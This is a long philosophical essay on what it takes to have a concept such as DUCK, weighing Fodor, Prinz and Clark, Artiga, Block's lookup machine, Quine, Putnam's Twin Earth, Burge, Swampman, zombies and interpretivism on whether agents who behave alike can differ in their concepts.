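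Jesse Prinz has also proposed a theory of concepts in which whatever first caused a concept helps to settle what it refers to, so two agents can have different concepts even if they would always act alike. It is not obvious that this theory fits with his view that concepts are tied to action.

### The argument in steps

The argument below is a reconstruction based on Fodor's paper and the abstract of Prinz and Clark's reply. The ducks and the pair of agents in step 3 are additions for illustration.

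1. According to Fodor, having DUCK is just being able to think about ducks as such.
2. An agent can have that ability without being able to recognise ducks, reason about them or act on its thoughts about them.
3. So an agent could have DUCK and never act at all. Two agents could also have all the same dispositions to act and speak, although only one of them had DUCK.
4. In evolved creatures, thinking exists to guide action, and what a thought is about depends partly on its connection with action.
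5. So Fodor's criterion leaves out something on which the concepts of evolved creatures depend.

In step 3, the two agents would act in exactly the same ways. They would call the same birds ducks, feed or avoid the same ones, and say the same things about their own thoughts. They may or may not share the same internal workings, surroundings or history. The only stipulated difference is that one of them can think about ducks as such and the other cannot.

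Fodor's definition alone does not establish the claim about two agents, because something must also produce the right behaviour in the agent without DUCK. The agent with BARKER in place of DOG is not quite an example, since Fodor accepts that a silent dog could reveal that it lacks DOG. So his criterion does not rule out a perfect imitator, but he has not shown that one is possible.

The argument is meant to object to Fodor, not to prove that such a pair exists. A follower of Fodor could accept the first three steps and regard the pure reflector as an odd but possible thinker. The dispute is therefore about step 4 and whether a fact about evolved creatures can show what it is to have a concept.

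### What Fodor says about thought and action

An agent might think there is a duck on the path, want not to tread on it, and tread on it anyway, as people sometimes do through clumsiness or distraction. But if none of the agent's thoughts about ducks had ever made any difference to how it treats ducks, it could still have the concept DUCK on Fodor's criterion. Prinz and Clark's complaint has some force here, because it is hard to see why we would describe the agent's states as thoughts about ducks at all.

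Fodor accepts that thoughts cause behaviour, but he denies that guiding action is part of what it is to have a concept. If having a concept is a disposition, thought explains behaviour in the way that fragility explains why a glass broke. Fodor prefers to treat thinking about a duck as an event, which can cause other events much as one billiard ball moves another. He also suggests that an agent sorts by a criterion when a representation of that criterion plays the right kind of causal role in the sorting, so concepts can guide action on his account too.

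Fodor's discussion of pain shows why he resists a closer link between concepts and action. He reads Wittgenstein as holding that having a concept typically involves knowing a criterion for applying it. For other people's pain, the criterion would be behaviour, such as limping or crying out. But an agent that sorted people by this behaviour might have only the concept of the behaviour, not the concept PAIN. Similarly, an agent that throws bread to exactly the right birds may be thinking of them as ducks, or merely as birds that eat bread.

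This is a good objection to the view that action alone determines which concept an agent has, but it is less effective against the view that action is one of several things that matter. On that view, perception and inference could help distinguish DUCK from BREAD-EATING BIRD, while having either concept would still require a connection with action.

### Paralysis, idle thought and abstract thought

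A birdwatcher who loses all movement, even of the eyes, can still think about ducks. So having the concept DUCK can't require moving, or even being able to move. Prinz and Clark could reply that the birdwatcher's thoughts are still connected to plans in the right way, and would guide movement if the nerves worked. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the link with action internal to the agent. A judge would see no behaviour, and would have to find out how the thoughts were connected to plans that were never carried out.

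Someone paralysed from birth is a harder case because they have never carried out a bodily plan. One could reply that they still perform mental actions, such as directing attention or deliberately recalling a sound. Prinz and Clark say that some of the actions thinking guides are more obscure than others. But if choosing what to think about next counts as an action, an agent that never moves could still act, and Prinz and Clark would have little left to disagree with Fodor about. If only bodily action counts, their view seems to deny concepts to someone who may well have them.

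Idle thoughts are less of a problem for Prinz and Clark. Fodor mentions Swann, the character in Proust's novel who cannot stop thinking about Odette. Many of those thoughts presumably led to no action, but a thought that guides no action can still involve a concept that guides action at other times. Prinz and Clark need only say that the concept must have such uses, not that every thought involving it must guide action.

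Abstract thought is harder for defenders of action to explain. A mathematician thinking about infinite sets cannot do anything to one. They can write a proof, which is an action, but the natural explanation is that they write what they do because of what they are thinking. It would be strange to say that their thought is about infinite sets because of the marks they then make. A similar problem arises for things too distant for us to affect, such as Fodor's unreachable dogs. Defenders of action can at least reply that DOG gets its content by guiding how we deal with nearby dogs, but they cannot say this about a concept whose instances are all out of reach.

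### "No evolved creature is like that"

Even if every evolved thinker acts on its thoughts, it does not follow that acting is part of what thinking is. Every animal with a heart may also have kidneys, but having kidneys is not part of having a heart. Natural selection would probably produce thinkers that act whether or not Fodor was right about concepts, because an animal that thought but never acted would soon starve.

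But Fodor cannot dismiss the biology altogether. He does not claim that the view he attacks is necessarily false, so evidence about how actual minds work is relevant. If the best account of why a bird's internal state represents ducks mentioned what the state does for the bird, that would support Prinz and Clark.

Such an account would still apply only to birds. An agent that did not evolve, or a pure reflector, might get the contents of its thoughts in some other way. Suppose a reflector has working eyes and ears but no means of acting, and ducks reliably cause one of its internal states. If law-like connections with the world give concepts their content, as Fodor thinks, that state could be about ducks. To show that nothing could be a pure reflector, Prinz and Clark would need to explain why this connection is not enough. The observation that no evolved creature is a pure reflector does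 not explain that.

### Proxytypes

In *Furnishing the Mind* (2002), Prinz argues that human concepts are copies of perceptual representations, or combinations of such copies. He calls them proxytypes. On this theory, which Cain (2012) discusses in *The Proxytype Theory of Concepts*, proxytypes belong to networks in long-term memory, and a thinker can call them into working memory. The network for DUCK might contain the outline of a duck on water, a waddle, a quack and the feel of feathers. A person could call up different parts of this network when thinking about a pond and when planning dinner.

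Memory matters because an agent can tell things apart without remembering them. A contributor to the National Humanities Center (2010) describes concepts as mental items that let a thinker recognise the same object or kind on different occasions. The contributor also points out that people can distinguish shades of colour without being able to remember the exact shades. On this description, an agent that could tell a duck from a goose only while both were in view would not yet have the concept DUCK.

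Unlike Fodor's atomic concepts, proxytypes have parts, but Prinz treats reference as a separate relation between the concept and things in the world. If the parts determined what a concept refers to, DUCK would refer to whatever best fitted the stored outline and quack, and a good enough decoy might fit them as well as a duck does.

Artiga (2014), in *Prinz's Naturalistic Theory of Intentional Content*, explains why that relation cannot simply be causation. Snakes cause people to think SNAKE, but so do lizards, and sticks at dusk. If the concept referred to all its causes, it would refer to sticks as well as snakes, and nobody could ever mistake a stick for a snake. Prinz therefore gives two conditions, which he thinks hold for the great majority of concepts. A concept C refers to Xs if and only if:

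1. an X was the incipient cause of C, which means that it caused the thinker to form C
2. Xs cause the thinker to use C in all nearby possible worlds where the thinker has C

Nearby possible worlds are ways things might easily have been. Ducks might have been slightly larger, for example, or the thinker's eyesight slightly different. The second condition is about what ducks would make the thinker think in these worlds, so it does not matter how many ducks the thinker has actually met. The condition also excludes things that were merely present at the start. Water may have helped cause a child's first thought about a duck, but water doesn't generally make the child think DUCK.

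The first condition excludes lookalikes. Philosophers often imagine a liquid called XYZ that looks and tastes exactly like water but has a different chemical make-up. XYZ would cause people to think WATER whenever they encountered it, so it meets the second condition. But it fails the first, because H2O caused them to form the concept.

Neither condition requires action. A reflector that could see ducks but never act could meet both, provided a duck had caused it to form the concept. If Prinz wants to deny that the reflector has DUCK, he will need a reason from another part of his view.

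### A duck and a decoy

Suppose Ann formed her concept when she saw a duck, and Ben formed his when he saw a mechanical decoy that looked, moved and sounded exactly like one. Since then both have met the same mixture of ducks and decoys, and neither can tell them apart. They call all of them "duck", throw them bread, and report thinking about a duck on the same occasions.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
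| What caused the concept to form | A duck | A decoy |
| What causes its use in nearby worlds | Ducks and decoys | Ducks and decoys |
| What it refers to, on Prinz's conditions | Ducks | Decoys |

Ann and Ben see the same decoy, and each has a thought they express as "that's a duck", but Ann's thought is false and Ben's is true. The only relevant difference between them is what they first saw when they formed their concepts, so a judge who tested them for years would not find it. A film of the day each concept formed would be better evidence than any test of their current behaviour. Ann and Ben could not settle the matter by reflecting either, since neither could tell what they first saw.

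One assumption in the example is that Ben does not defer to other people about what counts as a duck. Prinz treats deferential concepts differently because they involve a whole community, so the same concept can have several incipient causes. If Ben uses the word "duck" to mean whatever ornithologists mean by it, he can think about ducks even though he started with a decoy.

The other assumption is that Ann and Ben have concepts of a kind of thing, not of an appearance. Prinz adds a test for this. A concept is of a kind if Xs would still have caused its use had they looked different, and of an appearance if they would not. An appearance concept of ducks applies to anything that looks like a duck. If Ann and Ben have appearance concepts, their histories make no difference, because the duck and the decoy both looked like ducks.

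### Artiga's objections

The need for this extra test leads to Artiga's first objection. A monarch is a kind of butterfly, so if a monarch caused John to form a concept, a butterfly did too. If monarchs would cause him to use it in nearby worlds, so would some butterflies. Both conditions seem to allow the concept to refer to monarchs, butterflies, insects, or things that look like monarchs. By the same reasoning, Ann's concept might refer to ducks, birds, or things that look like ducks.

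Prinz's test separates kinds from appearances, so it can't settle whether a concept refers to monarchs or to butterflies, which are both kinds. Artiga therefore tries a more general test on Prinz's behalf, which is to look at possible worlds where something is one but not the other, and see which still causes the concept's use. Artiga thinks this fails as well, because people make mistakes in other possible worlds too. A butterfly that is not a monarch might still cause John to think MONARCH.

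Part of this objection depends on how we read the second condition. If "butterflies cause the thinker to use C" requires only that some butterflies do, then butterflies meet it. If it requires that butterflies in general do, they don't, since most butterflies would not make John think of monarchs. Sparrows would not make Ann think DUCK either, which is a reason to deny that her concept refers to birds. But this stricter reading does not rule out lookalikes. Viceroy butterflies resemble monarchs closely enough to deceive people systematically, and decoys deceive Ann every time. In these cases only the first cause is left to determine what the concept refers to, and the thing that first caused Ann's concept was both a duck and a duck-looking thing.

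A further objection concerns changes of meaning. Prinz considers someone who forms a concept from meeting an alligator, but then happens to meet only crocodiles and applies the concept to them. Artiga adds that this person might become an expert on crocodiles. Prinz's conditions still imply that the concept refers to alligators, so a lifetime of expert judgements about crocodiles would be wrong.

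Many children first encounter a duck as a bath toy or a drawing. If the first cause of a concept determines what it refers to, a child who starts this way and does not intend to defer to anyone may never think about real ducks, even after feeding many of them.

One of Prinz's two replies is that the person at some point forms a new concept, and that a crocodile causes this one. Artiga answers that this would have to happen at an exact moment. The fifty-fifth crocodile might be the last one the person wrongly took for an alligator, and the fifty-sixth the first they correctly took for a crocodile, even though nothing about the fifty-sixth need be special. Pointing out that many real changes have vague boundaries does not answer Artiga's objection, because Prinz's first condition needs a particular first cause and a vague boundary does not supply one.

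The other reply is to accept the result. Prinz compares a concept to a fly swatter, which remains a fly swatter even if its owner only ever uses it as a paperweight. Artiga finds two faults in the comparison. First, a tool gets its purpose from its maker's intentions, while Prinz wants to explain what concepts refer to without assuming any states that are already about something. Second, a tool can have more than one purpose, so the swatter can now be a paperweight too, but Prinz's conditions do not allow the alligator concept to be about crocodiles as well. The second fault seems more damaging, because one would want to say that the crocodile expert's alligator concept is also about crocodiles.

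Prinz's conditions can also make what a concept refers to depend on luck. Suppose someone has always applied one concept equally to two kinds of tree and has never deferred to an expert about them. It seems natural that the concept should cover both kinds, but Prinz's conditions make it refer only to whichever kind the person happened to see first. Letting it refer to "one kind or the other" would fix this example but would also let WATER refer to "H2O or XYZ", which the first condition was supposed to prevent.

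Artiga's last objection in the 2014 paper is that the second condition may be circular. Trees would cause us to think TREE in nearby worlds, but perhaps only because TREE already means tree. Prinz would then be using meaning to explain meaning. Drawing on the theory of proxytypes, Prinz could reply that trees would cause us to use the concept because they match stored perceptual representations, and that we can describe this match without saying what the concept means. But decoys match the stored representations of ducks just as well, so this reply still relies on the concept's first cause to distinguish ducks from decoys.

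An earlier paper, Artiga (2012), questions why the first cause should matter so much. It argues that Prinz gives no theoretical or empirical reason for this, and that the condition creates a problem with Swampman, an imaginary copy of a person that comes into existence by chance and so has no history.

The lack of a reason is especially awkward for Prinz. He and Clark criticise Fodor for separating concepts from action, yet whether a duck or a decoy caused Ben's concept makes no difference to anything Ben will ever do. Prinz could reconcile his criticism of Fodor with his view of Ben's case by saying that action helps to explain why an internal state is a concept at all, while the state's history determines what it refers to. Ann and Ben would then each have a concept that guides what they do, but only Ann's would be DUCK.

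## What can differ between two agents who behave alike

Ann and Ben act alike, but on Prinz's theory they think about different things because different things first caused their concepts. Other thought experiments support similar conclusions without relying on that theory. In the simplest, only the agents' behaviour has to match. In others, everything inside the agents has to match too, and in the most extreme, every physical fact has to match.

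Two agents who behave alike might differ in two ways. Their concepts might refer to different things, so that one thinks about ducks and the other thinks about decoys. Or one might have a concept while the other has none and merely produces the same words. In both cases one agent lacks DUCK, but the second is a much stronger claim, because it implies that the agent's words express no thought.

### A machine that looks up its answers

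Block's best-known argument against behaviourism is about intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason. His target is the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Familiar objections to behaviourism don't refute this view. An actor can feign pain without feeling any, but it is hard to see how anyone could perfectly feign intelligence without being intelligent. Block therefore describes a machine that does so:

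1. In an hour, a person can type only finitely many different strings of sentences.
2. A large team of programmers lists every string that reads as a conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
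4. The judge types another sentence, C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this until the hour is up.

Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies is the programmers'. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, which produces brilliant games but is no evidence that the man himself is brilliant.

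Applying the argument to concepts takes a further step. If the judge asks whether a decoy is a duck, the machine prints Aunt Bertha's answer. The word "duck" appears all over its tape, but the machine only compares whole conversations. The generality constraint would require one internal state that plays a part in all its replies about ducks, and the machine has no such state. So Aunt Bertha has DUCK while the machine seems to have no concepts at all, which makes this a case of the stronger claim.

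Block considers the objection that the machine is impossible. If there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is. This is a good reply to someone who defines intelligence by behaviour, but it does not show that a judge is ever likely to meet such a machine.

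Someone might instead add to the definition that an intelligent system must avoid this explosion in the number of possibilities. Block replies that this concedes his point, since the definition would then depend on how the system produces its answers. He also doubts that the addition would be enough. A computer might calculate the path of every particle in a person's body and use the results to control a robot. The system could behave exactly as that person would without storing any conversations, but Block thinks it would not be intelligent either.

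Other critics reject the premise that internal processing matters. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, held that we could credit a robot with knowing a language as rightly as we credit a human speaker, however different its mechanisms. Block agrees that Martians could be intelligent even if they processed information very differently from us. He rules out only certain kinds of processing, such as looking up complete conversations. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. A critic might point out, for example, that the machine could not continue a conversation beyond the length of its tapes. Block had already answered that people cannot continue forever either, because they die.

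The machine could also have a body. Block argues that an intelligent being's senses might distinguish only finitely many stimuli, so programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence of them. Peacocke imagined a similar case, in which a computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain, using a vast list of what a typical person would do. He concluded that the body has no beliefs or desires. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds this conclusion debatable, and adds that shrinking the computer and putting it inside the skull should make no difference to what we think.

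### One set of dispositions, several translations

Quine's best-known example, from 1960, is about a linguist trying to translate an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so "gavagai" could apply to any of these.

The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its tail, and ask whether this is the same gavagai. A yes would not settle whether the word refers to whole rabbits, because the linguist first has to translate the speaker's word for "same". A rival translator who takes "gavagai" to mean "rabbit part" can take the word for "same" to mean "belongs to the same animal as", and will also predict a yes. Quine thought that with enough adjustments of this kind, several translations could fit everything the speaker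 is disposed to say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes him as concluding that there is never a uniquely correct way to determine what a speaker means and believes.

Quine argues that there is no fact about what "gavagai" means, because behavioural dispositions don't settle its meaning and nothing else could. Byrne notes that the argument would be unaffected if the translator were God, so it doesn't depend on the translator's ignorance. Byrne traces the premise that nothing else could settle the meaning to Quine's verificationism, the doctrine that ties the meaning of a claim to what would confirm it.

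Critics can reject that premise by appealing to what happens inside the speaker. If an agent has an internal state that keeps track of one duck when it dives and comes up elsewhere, that is some reason to think the agent has the concept DUCK, and not merely DUCK STAGE. Appealing to what causes the agent's thoughts is less helpful, because whenever a duck causes a thought, some part of the duck also causes it.

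Any translation that fits one of two agents with the same dispositions also fits the other, so the example does not show that such agents can differ. Byrne makes a similar point about physical duplicates in identical surroundings. If it is indeterminate whether one has a certain belief, it is also indeterminate whether the other does. If Quine is right, the judge's mistake is to assume that each agent definitely has DUCK or definitely lacks it.

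### The same insides among different ducks

In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) argues that two traditional assumptions cannot both be true. The first is that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things it applies to. Together they imply that the word must apply to the same things for two speakers in the same psychological state.

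Putnam's counterexample is Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, which looks like water but isn't H2O. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, an Earth speaker called Oscar and his duplicate on Twin Earth had the same experiences and would have said the same things about "water". But Oscar's word applied to H2O and his twin's to XYZ, so their psychological state did not determine what the word applied to.

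The argument also needs a reason to think that "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750. Putnam says that someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means that anything else counts as water only if it is the same liquid as what is in the glass. Scientists may need decades to find out whether it is. An Englishman shown a glass of XYZ in 1750 would have mistakenly called it water.

Suppose, similarly, that the birds on Twin Earth's ponds look, sound and taste like ducks but have a different anatomy and no ancestors in common with ours. The two birdwatchers have the same insides, movements and words. Yet the Earth birdwatcher's word "duck" applies to ducks, while the twin's applies to the other birds.

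Putnam did not at first say that the twins think different thoughts. In *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975), he says he cannot tell an elm from a beech and his concepts of the two trees are exactly the same. Even so, his word "elm" refers to elms and his word "beech" refers to beeches. He used "concept" to mean something in the speaker's head, and denied that it settles what a word refers to.

Burge's *Other Bodies* (1982) argues that the contents of the twins' thoughts differ too. Burge contrasts the twins with Alfred, who believes of one apple that it is wholesome. If someone had swapped it for a rotten apple that looked the same, Alfred's belief would have been false, but his way of thinking about the apple would not have changed. On Burge's view, the twins do think in different ways. One hopes that there is water within twenty miles, and the other hopes that there is some of the other liquid.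 "Water" describes how the first twin thinks of what he wants, since we could not replace it with "H2O" or "the liquid that covers most of the Earth" and be sure of still describing his hope correctly. Applied to the ducks, this means that only the Earth birdwatcher has DUCK. The other birdwatcher has a different concept, so the case supports the weaker claim.

This reasoning does not apply to every concept. Chalmers, in *Twenty-First Excursus*, calls an expression "Twin-Earthable" if a speaker who isn't deferring to anyone could use it with one extension while a twin used it with another. "Water" is Twin-Earthable, but "zero" is not. DUCK presumably is too, if a thing's hidden nature helps determine whether it is a duck.

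Farkas (2003), in *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?*, presents externalists with a dilemma. Only some features of a thing matter to how we classify it, and the natural test is whether a feature enters into the thinker's cognitive perspective. If the difference between ducks and twin-ducks enters into the birdwatchers' perspectives, the birdwatchers also differ internally. If it does not, it is hard to see why it should give them different concepts. Putnam would reply that features nobody has noticed can still matter, because people can intend a word to apply to whatever shares a certain hidden nature before they know what that nature is. But some birdwatchers may not intend this, and someone who only wants to know which birds to feed might count both kinds as ducks.

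Putnam later said, in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* (1982), that he would translate the twin's word as "water", but that whether he treated it as the same word depended on why he was translating.

### Narrow content

Many philosophers accept that the two birdwatchers' concepts refer to different things but think the birdwatchers must also have something psychological in common. Both reach for bread when they see a bird on the pond, and it would be odd if each needed a different psychological explanation. What they share is called narrow content, which depends only on what is inside them, while wide content also depends on the world around them.

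Fodor at one time defended a version on which narrow content is a function, in the mathematical sense, from settings to wide contents. For the twins' duck thoughts, it would give these results:

- on Earth, a thought about ducks
- on Twin Earth, a thought about twin-ducks

The twins share the whole function and differ only in where they are. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (1996) describes the view that psychology needs only narrow content, because that is the content that corresponds to a person's dispositions to respond to stimulation.

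Putnam doubted that psychology should be restricted to states that depend on nothing outside the person. In the ordinary sense, a person can only be jealous of someone who exists. Under this restriction, we would have to redefine jealousy so that people could be jealous of their own hallucinations. Putnam thought that centuries of failure counted against such a psychology.

Narrow content is also hard to put into words. "That ducks float" already describes a thought about ducks, which the twin does not have. The content the twins share is neither true nor false until we specify which planet the thinker is on. A defender can accept this and say that narrow content explains what people do, while wide content explains whether their thoughts are true. But if having DUCK means being able to think about ducks, narrow content does not give both twins DUCK, because it is only something that DUCK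 has in common with the twin's concept.

### Having a concept without meeting its instances

*Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession* (Ball 2007) accepts the usual verdict that the twin lacks the concept WATER because his planet has no water. But it rejects the general rule that nobody can have the concept without having come into contact with water, since the thought experiment shows only that one person in one situation lacks it.

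In its simplest form, the rule is that a thinker can have a concept of a natural kind only after interacting with examples of it. Ball begins with a planet where hydrogen and oxygen exist but never combine. Chemists there could work out that H2O was possible and think about it without ever coming across any. One might limit the rule to concepts that are not made of simpler ones, which would exclude H2O because it contains HYDROGEN and OXYGEN. But Burge had imagined people on such a planet who had the illusion that a liquid filled their rivers. If their chemists guessed that it was H2O, these people would seem to have the simple concept WATER without having interacted with any water.

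Brian McLaughlin and Michael Tye therefore suggested that contact with a kind's ingredients could be enough. Ball answers that this weaker rule no longer explains the original verdict. Nothing in the story prevents XYZ from being a compound of ordinary elements. If it is, Oscar has encountered its ingredients, and the rule gives no reason to deny him the twin's concept.

Ball's own counterexample involves a planet called Unearth, which has no natural kinds in common with ours. Its inhabitants introduce the word "schmwater" for whatever on the planet at certain coordinates looks and tastes like their local liquid. By luck, that planet is Earth, so "schmwater" refers to water. The word passes into their religion, and later believers talk about schmwater without knowing how the word began. Ball thinks they have the concept WATER, even though neither water nor its ingredients ever affected them.

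The concept of schmwater may not be the same as our concept of water. Suppose an inhabitant of Unearth visited us, learned our word "water" and only later discovered that water is schmwater. The discovery would be news to the visitor, which would suggest two concepts by Peacocke's test. Ball's argument survives even if the concepts differ. He adds that the rule would still be false, because the believers would have a simple concept of a natural kind they had never been in contact with.

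For the same reason, a community that had never come across a duck might still be able to think about ducks, if it had some other way to fix what its word refers to. If an agent has never come across a duck, we have reason to ask how its thoughts could be about ducks, but we can't conclude from this alone that they aren't.

### The arthritis patient and the experts

Twin Earth needs a different liquid or different birds. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, changes only the way other people use a word. His argument has three steps:

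1. A patient has many true beliefs about arthritis but also thinks that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints. Surprised, he gives up the belief and asks what else could be wrong with his thigh.
2. Now imagine that the patient has the same body, the same experiences and the same history of hearing and saying words, up to the moment when he speaks to the doctor. In this version, doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh.
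3. In the second situation the word does not mean arthritis, and the patient has no other word that does. It is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept ARTHRITIS, so he has a different one.

Both patients say "I have arthritis in the thigh", but the first patient's belief is false and the second's may be true. Burge adds that the first patient could have died right after saying it, so the difference need not come from the doctor's correction. The same could apply to a birdwatcher who calls coots "ducks". Among English speakers, she is mistaken about ducks. Someone exactly like her would be right in a community that also used "duck" for coots, and would have a broader concept than ours. As with Twin Earth, each of these people has a concept of some kind.

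Putnam's division of linguistic labour helps explain why other people's usage might matter. Most people who wear gold rings cannot tell gold from a good imitation, but they rely on experts who can. A word like "gold" is therefore a tool that takes several people to use, as a steamship does.

Critics of Burge can deny that the first patient shares his doctor's concept. Gabriel Segal, who defends narrow content, argues that deferring to experts does not show that someone already has their concept. The patient may have had a broader concept all along, then adopted the doctor's so that he would use the word as the doctor does. The patient's surprise fits Burge's account better, since he seems to have learned something about his illness and not only about a word. But someone who had just replaced one concept with another might say exactly the same things, so we can't tell from the conversation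 which account is right.

Critics of externalism also argue from rationality. "Goosander" and "common merganser" are two names for one species of duck. A birdwatcher who does not know this might think that goosanders dive and common mergansers do not. She is not irrational, so she seems to have two concepts. If deferring to ornithologists gave her their single concept, she would believe that the same ducks dive and don't dive. Frances (2016), in *The Dual Concepts Objection to Content Externalism*, examines internalist arguments that use premises about concepts and rationality, and concludes that no repair could make them count against externalism. An externalist might say that the birdwatcher thinks of the ducks in two ways, but that both of her concepts refer to the same ducks because of how experts use the words.

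One can also accept Burge's verdict but draw a narrower conclusion from it. The philosopher Michael McKinsey denies that the example shows that everything people believe depends on their community, or that Putnam's result applies to all general terms.

### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and appears to write philosophy articles. His brain, his surroundings and the people around him are the same as Davidson's, and he differs only in having no past.

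Davidson concluded that Swampman, his replica, has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds he makes. Swampman appears to recognise Davidson's friends, but Davidson wrote that "it can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place". On this view, Swampman says "duck" at the right moments without having the concept DUCK, which Davidson had, or any other concept.

Millikan had described a similar double in 1984 and reached the same verdict, but mainly because the double has no ancestors, whereas Davidson was concerned with Swampman's lack of a personal history of dealing with things. Our organs have functions because of what they did for our ancestors, so they can work properly or fail. Nothing in Swampman's head exists for forming beliefs, and thinking is no more its function than making good soup for cannibals. Millikan infers that Swampman thinks neither truly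 nor falsely, and so does not think at all.

Millikan rejects the objection that psychology would apply to Swampman as well as it does to anyone else. She argues that a science needs a group whose members are alike for a reason. Humans are alike because of copying and natural selection, while Swampman is like Davidson because the two have the same structure. We can predict that Swampman will salivate by reasoning from humans to Davidson and then to Swampman, but no single explanation covers all three.

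Millikan also considers what decides reference when a person's history and present surroundings conflict. If someone secretly put Putnam in his double's place on Twin Earth, his past would connect his word "wife" with one woman and his present dispositions would connect it with another. Millikan thinks this is more than a dispute about words, because only history, not dispositions, can narrow down what a thought refers to.

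Many people have the opposite intuition. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls them Swampman intuitionists, and proposes as a compromise that content depends on structures that persist for a reason that gives them a function. Swampman's states might then soon have content, if the ones that help him find food persist because they help. Davidson's own reason would also weaken with time, because after a month of feeding ducks Swampman would have some history with them. This makes Davidson's verdict look odd, since Swampman might acquire the concept DUCK without any noticeable change in how he thinks or acts. A defender of Davidson could answer that a copy of a banknote can also become legal tender without changing, if the bank decides to accept it.

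### The zombie twin

A zombie, in philosophy, is a being that acts, functions and describes itself exactly as a conscious person does but has no experiences. It says a drake's head looks vivid green, but it has no visual experience. Some philosophers imagine a zombie as a physical duplicate of a person, with the same surroundings and history. Others require only the same functional organisation. Block mentions a body run by a crew of tiny people who reproduce the causal relations among an ordinary person's mental states.

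Many functionalists would reject the case of the zombie twin, because if functional organisation settles whether a being has experiences, the twin has them too. Other philosophers accept that a functional duplicate could lack experience but deny that an exact physical duplicate could.

Zombies, if they are possible, could still have the concept DUCK, because their internal states are related to ducks, bread and one another just as ours are. They would lack it if having DUCK required conscious experiences of ducks. Peacocke's condition for having RED mentions how things look, so on a strict reading a zombie could not have RED, even if it sorted objects by colour as well as we do.

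The clearer candidates are phenomenal concepts, which are concepts of what an experience is like. Philosophers usually introduce them with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour in a black-and-white room. When Mary leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. One explanation is that she gains a concept available only to those who have had the experience. A zombie would then lack the concept even though it talked about seeing red exactly as Mary does. This would be a case of the stronger claim, but only for one family of concepts.

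Ball (2009), in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, denies that any concepts are restricted in this way, using the kind of argument usually given for externalism. On his view, Mary can share concepts of colour experience with people outside her room before she has had the experiences, just as Burge's patient can share his doctor's concept of arthritis. Defenders of phenomenal concepts can reply that Mary has the concept in her room but masters it only when she sees red. Mary and a zombie would then differ in mastery, though both might have the concept.

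A zombie that lived among conscious people might acquire their concepts of experience by deferring to them, but in a world of only zombies there would be nobody to defer to.

### No facts beyond the best interpretation

Interpretationism rejects the gap that most of these examples depend on. Byrne, who calls the view interpretivism, states it like this:

x believes that p if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief to x.

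The interpreter is an idealised human being who starts with no knowledge of what the agent believes or wants. We can apply the view to concepts by saying that an agent has DUCK if the best interpretation credits it with thoughts about ducks as ducks. This differs from behaviourism because it refers to an interpreter's judgement, and because the interpreter may also need to know about the agent's surroundings. Byrne attributes the view to Davidson and Daniel Dennett, though he thinks their interpreters work in different ways.

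Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that a believer is any system whose behaviour the "intentional strategy" reliably predicts. An observer using this strategy treats the system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. A lectern is not a believer. We could say that it wants to stay where it is, but we already knew that it would not move.

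A thermostat is more predictable in this way, but Dennett denies that it has a concept of heat or of a boiler, because the same mechanism with different attachments could control the water level in a tank. If engineers gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, it would be harder to find another situation in which the same internal organisation would work, and fewer interpretations would fit. Eventually we would have practically no choice but to accept one interpretation, though Dennett thinks that others are always possible in principle. If two interpretations tied for best, there would be no further fact about which was right.

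On this view, two agents with the same dispositions, surroundings and history cannot differ in whether they have DUCK, because an interpreter would have no grounds for treating them differently. If the interpreter looks only at behaviour, this applies to Block's machine too. Dennett thinks his criterion severely limits what could be inside a real believer, but this does not answer Block, who needs the machine only to be logically possible.

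Byrne objects that an interpreter can miss beliefs. Someone walking alone notices a rabbit, shows no sign of it and soon forgets it. If a hunter had come along just afterwards, the walker would have mentioned the rabbit, so the walker did believe there was one. An interpreter would have to know what the walker would have done in situations that never arose to discover this belief. People do not have that knowledge when they interpret one another, so Byrne concludes that the view is false if the interpreter is an idealised version of an ordinary person.

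It is also unclear whose interpretation counts as the best. In *Interpretivism and norms*, Curry (2020) argues that people attribute beliefs by many different standards, and that interpretationists should accept that there may be no single answer across interpreters. This could mean that an agent has DUCK by one interpreter's standards and lacks it by another's.

### A different concept or none

Block's machine and Swampman support the stronger claim about DUCK. The machine is the more convincing case, because nothing inside it could plausibly be a concept of ducks. But it gives no reason to deny the concept to an agent that shares an ordinary thinker's functional organisation. Only Swampman gives such a reason, and the verdict on him depends on a disputed claim about history. A judge who accepts Twin Earth and the arthritis case, but not Swampman, can say that an agent with that organisation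 has some concept, and that the open question is which one.
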